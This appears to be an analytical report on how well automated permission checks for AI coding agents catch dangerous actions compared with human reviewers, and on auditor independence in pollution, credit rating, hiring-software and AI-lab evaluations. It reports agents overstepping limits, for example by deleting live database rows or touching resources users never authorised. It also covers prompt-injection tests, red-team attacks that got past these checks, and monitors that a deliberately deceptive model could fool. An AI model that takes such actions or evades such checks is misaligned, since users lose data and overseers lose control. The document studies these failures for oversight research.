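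People have done much better in at least one other study. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages. Participants who had to approve or block each action based on a plain-language description blocked 59.6% of these, more than four times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers. The plain language may not explain the difference, because Yan's tasks were also easier to understand, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were improper, which probably kept people alert.

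Yan's experiment also gives a reason for caution about having a person decide on the actions that an automated check doesn't allow. For another group of participants, a model allowed eight routine actions and asked the participant about the other ten, including all seven improper ones. Participants approved 46% of the improper actions. Not all of these approvals were mistakes, though. Most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which hardly seems dangerous. If the system had blocked all ten actions instead of asking, it would have stopped every improper one, along with three that the task required.

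### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's second comparison uses real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, defined as a score of 7 or above, includes deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions.

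These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they are weak evidence of how often harm occurs in each mode. If users ran a million sessions in each mode, and Anthropic's systems flagged 10,000 manual sessions and 30,000 auto mode sessions, the published rates would mean 630 sessions with serious harm under manual approval and 720 under auto mode. Anthropic's article doesn't give the number of sessions in each mode or the share that its systems flagged.

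Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so those who follow that advice do their riskiest work under manual approval. Some of the difference between the modes could therefore come from the work rather than the check. The comparison could also be biased in the opposite direction, because auto mode sessions may last longer and give the agent more chances to do harm. In addition, a model graded the sessions. If it misses the same kinds of harm as the model behind auto mode, it will overlook some of the harm that auto mode let through.

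### The tests Anthropic commissioned

Anthropic also brought in two outside firms. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes this as a pilot to develop methods and practices for such tests. Apollo showed Anthropic a set of successful attacks, Anthropic improved the check, and Apollo tested it again. The share of all attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%.

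That total includes attacks that Anthropic had seen and could prepare for. Apollo also withheld a separate set of attacks from the company. On that set, the improved check caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. If the earlier version also missed 12% of this set, the improved one would miss about 8%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks.

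The other firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack an agent that reads it. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, the average success rate was still only 0.09%, or about two in 2,160 attempts across the three models. The test is good evidence that the models resist these attacks, but there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

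OpenAI's Codex did worse, with 5.83% of attacks succeeding under Auto-review. Anthropic discloses two limits of this comparison. Trajectory Labs connected both agents to a browser through its own software, without the protections in the companies' own browser tools, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time the results came out.

In a response the next day, the software developer Simon Willison agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison also wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. Within three weeks, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), Willison reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that, by Rehberger's account, got past auto mode about 80% of the time. Testing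 against a fixed set of attacks can't rule out that an untested attack will succeed.

### The company's case for the change

Anthropic's best argument for auto mode is that many users had already stopped reviewing the agent's actions. Someone who had been running Claude Code with permission checks off gains a check by switching to auto mode. Auto mode also sets aside broad rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code without asking. The company uses auto mode for its own work and reports that the check there flagged commands that would have shut down hundreds of graphics processors during training jobs.

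The benefit of auto mode is much less clear for users who read every command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, called the switch "arguably a regression" for people who approve each action carefully, and said auto mode was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The company's August study instead compared auto mode with the average user, which allowed the company to report that auto mode had matched or beaten manual review on every measure. Both assessments can be right, because most users are not careful reviewers. But the August study didn't test careful reviewers, so it can't show how much they would lose by switching.

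Anthropic still says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and it still advises users to review high-stakes production changes personally. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user therefore makes the decisions in the sessions where the agent is causing the most trouble. But if users review no better than the testers did, they will approve most of the dangerous commands they see.

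Anthropic first made auto mode the default for individual and team plans, and kept it optional for large organisations to give their administrators time to review it. Auto mode is now the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), although users and administrators can choose another mode.

### OpenAI's evaluation

OpenAI had published its own evaluation in April. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how Auto-review works with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With Auto-review, Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often than it does with manual approval.

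OpenAI separately measured the usability and safety of Auto-review, its automated check on agents' actions. In the usability test, Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests that users inside OpenAI had approved. The safety test used mostly synthetic cases because dangerous actions are rare in real traffic. Auto-review denied 90.3% of "overeager" actions, in which an agent tries to help but does something the user didn't authorise, such as weakening a security setting.

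The 99.1% measures how often the check agrees with users, and Trębacz and colleagues themselves argue that users approve commands without fully understanding them. The figure therefore shows how rarely the check will get in a user's way, but not whether its approvals are safe.

In the results table, Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections, but this figure covers only three categories: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. The rate for all categories, which include destructive deletions and tampering with data, was 90.2% and appears in a footnote instead of the table. Trębacz and colleagues say that the additional misses were mostly not serious and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed with the check, and they may be right.

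OpenAI did not measure how many dangerous actions people catch, so its evaluation can't show whether Auto-review is safer than the human approvals it replaces. Its 90.3% result could be much better than human review, or worse. Trębacz and colleagues are otherwise frank about the limits. They found cases in which someone could mislead the check, and they warn that it won't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. OpenAI also states in its documentation that Auto-review evaluates only actions for which the agent asks to cross a boundary, so it never examines most of what the agent does.

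### Why reported miss rates range from 6% to 81%

Published tests of these checks give very different results, and only Anthropic's August study measured people on the same dangerous actions.

| Test | Missed by the check | Missed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March: 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | – |
| Apollo Research: synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% | – |
| OpenAI, April: synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | – |
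| Anthropic, August: 1,053 planted commands | 11% | 86.4% |
| Anthropic, March: 52 real overeager actions | 17% | – |
| AmPermBench, April: 142 unsafe actions | 81% | – |

In March, Anthropic called auto mode's 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it came from real mistakes by its agent. But auto mode missed about nine of 52 mistakes, which is compatible with a true rate of 8% to 30%. The 11% rate in August is well within that range, so the two figures don't establish that auto mode improved.

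Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out actions that nobody noticed, and the check might have done better or worse on those. A human catch rate calculated from the same cases would also have been misleading, since some were included only because a person had caught them.

The 17% miss rate was also partly a design choice. In auto mode, a fast filter marks suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reasons about the ones it marked. The filter alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions but would have blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. A company that wants agents to work without interruption has a reason to use both stages, and so do most of its users. Choosing between these settings is much like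 setting the margin in a noninferiority study.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), by Ji, Li and colleagues, who had no stated connection with Anthropic, tested Claude Code's auto mode. They built AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately vague requests for routine maintenance, such as deleting old files or cancelling computing jobs. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up "my stale job" when several similar jobs belonged to other people. Claude Code attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected things the user hadn't authorised it to touch, and auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81%.

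Much of the gap comes from file edits that auto mode doesn't check. It lets the agent edit files inside the user's project freely because developers can normally review and undo such edits later. In AmPermBench, some of those files recorded the state of jobs and stored data, so an edit could do the same damage as a command. Unchecked edits accounted for 51 of the 115 misses. Auto mode also missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it did examine (70%) and blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones.

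The remaining difference probably arises because the studies tested different kinds of mistakes. The planted commands in Anthropic's study were clearly dangerous. In AmPermBench, a command to cancel a job was fine for one job and wrong for the next on the list. Auto mode is poorly equipped to distinguish such cases because it reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the results of earlier commands, which might show who owns the job. Anthropic withholds those results on purpose so that hostile text in them can't influence the check. Ji and colleagues emphasize that their stress test doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% figure. They tested only one model, in April, and ran each request once.

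They had no human reviewers either. A user who asked to cancel a job may well notice that the agent has picked a colleague's job instead, or may click "allow" as usual. If people do catch such mistakes, they would add more than 0.6 percentage points to the check, and a study that planted only clearly dangerous commands would not have detected that gain.

Academic evaluators can also have a stake in the result. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a check that reads only a command's text can miss what the command will do. They compared auto mode and five other systems with their own, which runs each command in isolation and examines the effects before deciding. Their system allowed the least harm on both sets of tasks, one of which they built to contain the problem their system solves. They also ran auto mode with another company's model making the decisions, so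 their results don't measure the version Anthropic's customers use.

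## Who pays and picks the auditor

An evaluator can be separate from the organisation it assesses and still depend on it. Anthropic commissioned Apollo Research, a separate organisation, to test auto mode. PwC had no part in creating Robodebt, but it collected its full fee for a report on the scheme that it never delivered. To judge how independent an assessment is, readers need to know who chose the evaluator, who pays, who sets the scope, what data and people the evaluator can reach, who can cut or delay the report, and who decides whether to rehire the evaluator. Most of this is in the contract, so outsiders can check it if the contract is public.

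The choice of auditor can bias a result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose the reviewers in the running example catch 25% of errors, above the 15% they need to break even. Ten honest auditors would each estimate that rate, and differences in method and luck would give their estimates a standard deviation of 8 percentage points around the true value. An office that could foresee which of the ten would report the lowest figure would get an estimate of about 13% on average, and could use it to justify ending review. An auditor chosen at random would report less than 15% about one time in nine. Real sponsors can't predict results this well, but they can read an auditor's earlier reports to guess whether the next estimate will be low.

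The prospect of further work gives the auditor a reason to please the client. If an auditor makes a profit of $40,000 on each annual assessment, and expects four more years of work only if it finds human review unnecessary, that finding is worth $160,000 more to it than the opposite one. A flat fee doesn't remove this incentive, because the incentive comes from future assessments.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

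The best evidence that such arrangements change what auditors report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules already included safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for filing false reports.

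Nobody thought the system worked. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200–300). Plants in the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left 240 in the old one. Under the new system, each plant had to use a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited plants of this class themselves, made unannounced visits to remeasure a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually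 within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also rechecked a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. In 29% of cases, the auditor had reported a reading within the legal limit, but the recheck found one above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would look plausible. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

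A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if the regulator learned how much they polluted.

The same audit firms reported more truthfully at the plants that could not choose or pay them. In the second year, 15 of the 34 working firms had plants in both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues still found the improvement when they compared each firm with itself. This suggests that the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors.

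The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, a better-paid auditor could take both the fee and a bribe. Rechecks would be a weak deterrent if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped by itself, but the experiment doesn't show that random assignment or central payment would work alone.

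Under the old system, qualifications, rotation and the threat of losing a certificate had not prevented widespread false reporting. The new system had no clear effect on whether plants submitted audits. About three in ten plants in each group submitted none, so making auditors more honest does not help when an organisation avoids the audit.

A pollution reading is easier to recheck than an evaluation of human review, because a second instrument can measure the same chimney. A second evaluator of human review would have to judge the same cases again, and experts may disagree about them. But stored cases don't change between visits as a factory's emissions do, and an evaluator can't know which ones will be rechecked. If each case has a one-in-five chance of being rechecked and an evaluator has misreported ten of them, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten will be rechecked.

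### Bond ratings and expert witnesses

Credit ratings come closer to isolating the effect of payment. Rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. Investors used to pay for these judgements, but the agencies later began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974, so for a few years issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid Standard & Poor's.

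*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors were paying for them. After Standard & Poor's began to charge issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds with a stronger conflict of interest, meaning those that were expected to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality.

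Since both agencies rated the same bonds, a general improvement in borrowers' finances can't explain the rise. But the evidence comes from one switch by one agency, and agreement with Moody's doesn't show which ratings were more accurate. The evidence also doesn't fully separate the effect of being paid by issuers from the effect of being chosen by them, because issuers that pay an agency can also threaten to stop paying it. The link with expected fees suggests that this pressure mattered.

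Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies that support the same conclusion. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and one by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied ratings of complex debt products within a single agency and found that its surveillance team made more accurate judgements than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings. An organisation that has to assess its own human review might therefore gain something by giving the job to people who don't deal with the vendor.

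Experts can favour a side even when nobody selects them for their views. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' case files for risk. The researchers told some that they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defence. Those who believed the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores. The difference was larger on a psychopathy checklist, which requires much judgement, than on a scale based mostly on facts such as age and past convictions.

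The researchers decided which side each expert worked for, so the difference can't come from lawyers picking sympathetic experts. Lawyers pick the experts in real trials, which probably widens the difference. The result also suggests that some bias may remain when a public fund pays an evaluator who still thinks of the job as helping the vendor, particularly on questions that need judgement, such as whether a reviewer's objection to an output was reasonable. The fund would do better to keep the evaluator from seeing either side as the client.

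### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City adopted one of the first laws to require outside audits of AI, and it lets companies choose the auditor. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

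The law defines independence mainly as having no ties to the tool. The auditor can't have helped to develop, sell or use it, and can't hold a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the employer or vendor still picks and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did, and nobody rechecks a sample of the results. City rules set most of the audit's scope. The auditor compares how often the tool selects or favours candidates of different sexes, races and ethnicities, but doesn't have to check whether it picks good employees or whether recruiters notice its mistakes.

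Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the city's rules interpret this narrowly. The tool's output must be the only factor in the decision, count for more than any other factor, or overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by saying that its recruiters give the output no more weight than another factor. This gives employers the same incentive to exaggerate human review that US agencies have when they classify their systems.

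Employers have published few audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites as a job applicant would, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider can't tell whether the other employers broke the law, used no such tool, or decided that their tool fell outside the legal definition. An employer that dislikes its audit results can stop using the tool and publish nothing, so the published audits may look better than the full set.

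*Auditing Work* (2024), by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, is based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners and concludes that the law had not created an effective auditing system. Auditors had trouble getting data from the companies, and people in the field disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

The city's enforcement later received the kind of recheck that the audits lack. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies and doesn't need the city's permission, reported on the department in charge of the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two in two years. Candidates rarely know that software has rejected them, so complaints were unlikely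 to reveal much.

### Self-assessment in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, most providers of listed high-risk systems assess their own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the result before the system goes on sale. One requirement is that people can effectively oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, staying alert to automation bias, and overriding or stopping it. The company that sells the system therefore judges whether its customers' staff will be able to correct it.

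Outside assessment applies mainly to products such as medical devices, for which older EU laws often require it, and to some biometric systems whose providers haven't fully followed official technical standards. The assessors, called notified bodies, must be approved by a national authority and independent of the provider, but the provider normally chooses and pays them. The exception is biometric systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities, which a public regulator assesses instead.

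Self-assessment is cheaper, the provider knows the system best, and there may not be enough qualified assessors for every product. Regulators can also inspect the documents later and impose fines. The Gujarat results also give reason not to expect too much from outside assessors alone, because the auditors who filed false reports there were officially certified outsiders. An assessor chosen and paid by the provider may add expertise without adding much independence.

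### Outsiders without access

Outside auditors usually know less about a system than the people who built it, and may misjudge it as a result. A review of a Google DeepMind safety case shows what outsiders can and can't assess without the company's help. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind's, published in 2025, argued that the Gemini 2.5 Pro model was incapable of causing severe harm through scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers don't want.

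Part of the argument relies on human oversight. DeepMind reasoned that a company's ordinary oversight of its employees stops all but the most skilled from doing severe harm. A scheming AI under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the best humans to do such harm, and DeepMind's tests indicated that Gemini was not. DeepMind's reasoning assumes that k, the catch rate in the break-even calculation, is close to 100% for the most harmful actions of anyone less skilled than the best humans.

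*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by a team from two AI governance groups and a London university, found little support for that premise. DeepMind had labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat models or worked examples, only a short paragraph that they considered an intuitive analogy. They also offered counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Ordinary controls failed to stop the change in both cases, even though nobody had hidden anything.

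The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one, because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. DeepMind's premise was general, so one severe failure under ordinary oversight is enough to show that it needs evidence, even though both cases were accidents at other companies and Google's controls may be better. To repair the argument, DeepMind would need measurements of how often Google's own controls stop harmful changes.

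The reviewers needed no special access to find this weakness because DeepMind had published its reasoning, and they praised the company for publishing it. Each reviewer worked about one day a week for three months, and together they spent roughly four person-months. Their knowledge came largely from safety engineering in other industries, so outsiders can bring expertise that a developer lacks.

The reviewers couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. They also had no description of the oversight that would apply and no hazard analysis. DeepMind may have had good answers in unpublished documents. The reviewers' only contact with the company was some clarification at the start and a chance for DeepMind to comment on a draft near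 the end.

Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such gaps can be dangerous. Outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. By then, a company may have used it internally for months, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, which a test of the model can't reveal. Apollo gives the example of a recent attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, which happened much earlier in development than these tests. Apollo stands to gain from wider access for evaluators, but a reviewer who can't see how a company monitors its agents can't say whether people would catch the agents' mistakes.

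### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, was receiving employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, and Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that the company can't veto their reports.

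Payment is a smaller problem here than access. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for this work. Companies supply only access and free use of their models. METR wouldn't lose a fee if it displeased Anthropic, but it could lose the access it needs for its work.

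METR has used its position to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, though it agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and badly framed, and had counted a missing answer as a "no" in its summary.

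A later case shows what auditors can learn from access to unpublished material. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which could read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That view would have been hard to reach from the public report alone. This matters for human oversight because people can check less of the research as AI does more of it.

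METR reviewed the August report as part of a wider study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

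Readers can't do much to narrow that range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help competitors, which is a legitimate concern. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. Such a disclosure lets readers discount the report for the missing evidence, but they still can't check whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly.

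Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

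The published criticisms count against the idea that METR is too close to Anthropic to find fault. But METR agreed in both reviews that catastrophic risk was low, so neither shows what would happen if it concluded that Anthropic had to stop something profitable. Gyges's point about revocation is harder to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors governments place inside banks, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its supervisors.

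### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI kept more control over its outside evaluators. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the fullest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

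Transluce's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI examining the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. OpenAI must approve each person on the team and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may say publicly which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. Transluce can take disagreements with OpenAI to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

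The table compares these terms with the audits in Gujarat and New York.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | Local Law 144 | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Plant | Random draw | Employer or vendor | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Who pays | Plant | Central fund | Employer or vendor | Nobody, apart from computing costs |
| Who sets the scope | The state | The state | The city | OpenAI and Transluce |
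| Access | Three visits a year | Three visits, with surprise rechecks | Data that companies supply | What OpenAI approves |
| Who gets the report | Plant and regulator | Plant and regulator | Employer, which posts a summary | The public, after redactions; the board committee in full |
| Who decides on the next audit | Plant | New random draw | Employer or vendor | OpenAI, if Transluce agrees |

The experiment was the only case in which the audited organisation didn't choose its auditor. Transluce's terms are better than New York's on payment and publication, but worse on scope, because a city rule applies without the company's consent.

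The other assessors have different terms. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert human control and whether anyone would notice. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the conditions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

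That rule could protect against rumours and misunderstandings. But an employee may be the only source for the fact that reviewers routinely approve actions without reading them, since a log records an approval but not how carefully anyone considered it. Apollo could confirm the employee's account by planting errors for reviewers to catch, if OpenAI allowed it.

Assessors also have limited contact with employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if employees who are not on an approved list contact Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said that interviews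 help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak with people not on the list.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, is the least like an auditor. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but a possible takeover is a much larger financial tie than an audit fee. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as a whole because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but says it falls short of Altman's promise.

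An auditor with access may still be barred from publishing what it finds. Transluce will be able to examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement forbids it to publish results about such models. The board's safety committee will receive the full findings and could act on them. Everyone else will see only the results for released models, although Apollo argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is still using a model internally.

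## How to make an assessment resistant to motivated design

An evaluator with full access and no financial ties can still produce a misleading result if the sponsor has already decided what to test, how much loss to accept and whether anyone will see the report. An organisation can protect these decisions with a seven-step procedure. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and most of the evidence for its parts comes from medicine, psychology and economics.

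Suppose a benefits agency uses software to decide 100,000 claims a year, and a person checks every decision before it takes effect. Of these claims, 70,000 are renewals and 30,000 are new disability claims. Each check costs $15, so review costs $1.5 million a year, and the agency wants to know whether it can stop the checks.

### Step 1: Decide who must prove what

Assessments often end without a clear answer, and each side can then present the result as support for its own view. A vendor will point out that the study found no significant harm, and a union that it did not prove safety. The agency can prevent this by writing down at the start what each side has to show and what happens if neither succeeds.

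People who want to keep review should bear some of the burden of proof. Green's proposal does this by requiring agencies to show that their human oversight works. It would also require them to obtain democratic approval for their justifications.

The agency in the example could adopt a rule that it will end review of a group of claims only if the software makes serious errors in fewer than 0.1% of them, with 95% confidence, and reviewers prevent less than $15 of loss per claim. A serious error is one that wrongly stops a payment or creates a false debt above $1,000. If it remains unclear whether either condition is met, review continues for a year, after which the agency must test again or change how it reviews.

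The 0.1% ceiling comes from the agency's costs. If a serious error costs $15,000 on average, including the claimant's losses, then at error rates below 0.1%, even catching every serious error through review would prevent less than $15 of loss per claim. The ceiling still allows up to 70 serious errors a year among the renewals, and the agency should say so publicly.

No experiment shows that agreeing on a default in advance improves such decisions. But some default always applies when the data are unclear, and if the agency hasn't chosen one, the most influential party will choose it after seeing the results. The drawback of a strict rule is that some good software will fail the test.

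### Step 2: Separate the savings from the margin

Ending review of the renewals would save the agency $1.05 million a year. If the managers who need that money also set the limit on serious errors, they can raise it until the software passes, and may sincerely believe the higher limit is reasonable. Someone whose budget doesn't depend on the result should set the endpoints and margins. The state auditor could appoint a small panel that includes a representative of claimants. Managers and reviewers would advise the panel on costs and on how claims go wrong, but would have no vote.

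The closest evidence comes from Gujarat, where auditors reported pollution far more truthfully under a system that stopped factories from choosing and paying them. That reform changed who took the measurements but not the legal limits, so it is only indirect evidence for this step. A panel also costs money, and its members know less about benefits than the agency's staff do.

The panel can ask the opponents to design the test together, a method scientists call adversarial collaboration. Researchers who disagree plan a joint study, write down what each side predicts and what each result would mean, and then run the study, often with a neutral arbiter.

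The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in the lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, argues that bias enters when researchers design a study, because they pick experiments they expect to support their views. An opponent pushes for experiments that could embarrass them. Kahneman learned why predictions should be written down when he and the psychologist Anne Treisman tried to settle a disagreement by experiment. Each agreed beforehand that a certain result would contradict their own view, but each found a way to explain that result when it came. Kahneman's later protocol makes an arbiter responsible for keeping records. Both sides also accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose another.

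Neuroscientists used this approach to test two theories of consciousness. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) describes how supporters of both theories and neutral researchers registered their predictions, with criteria for passing and failing. Neutral teams then collected and analysed brain recordings from 256 people, using a third of the sample to refine their methods and the rest for the final test. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories. Even so, the researchers declined to give a verdict, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, and supporters of one theory published their own reading of the data. Unlike the researchers, the agency can't leave its question open, because it has to decide whether anyone checks tomorrow's claims. It therefore still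 needs the default from the first step.

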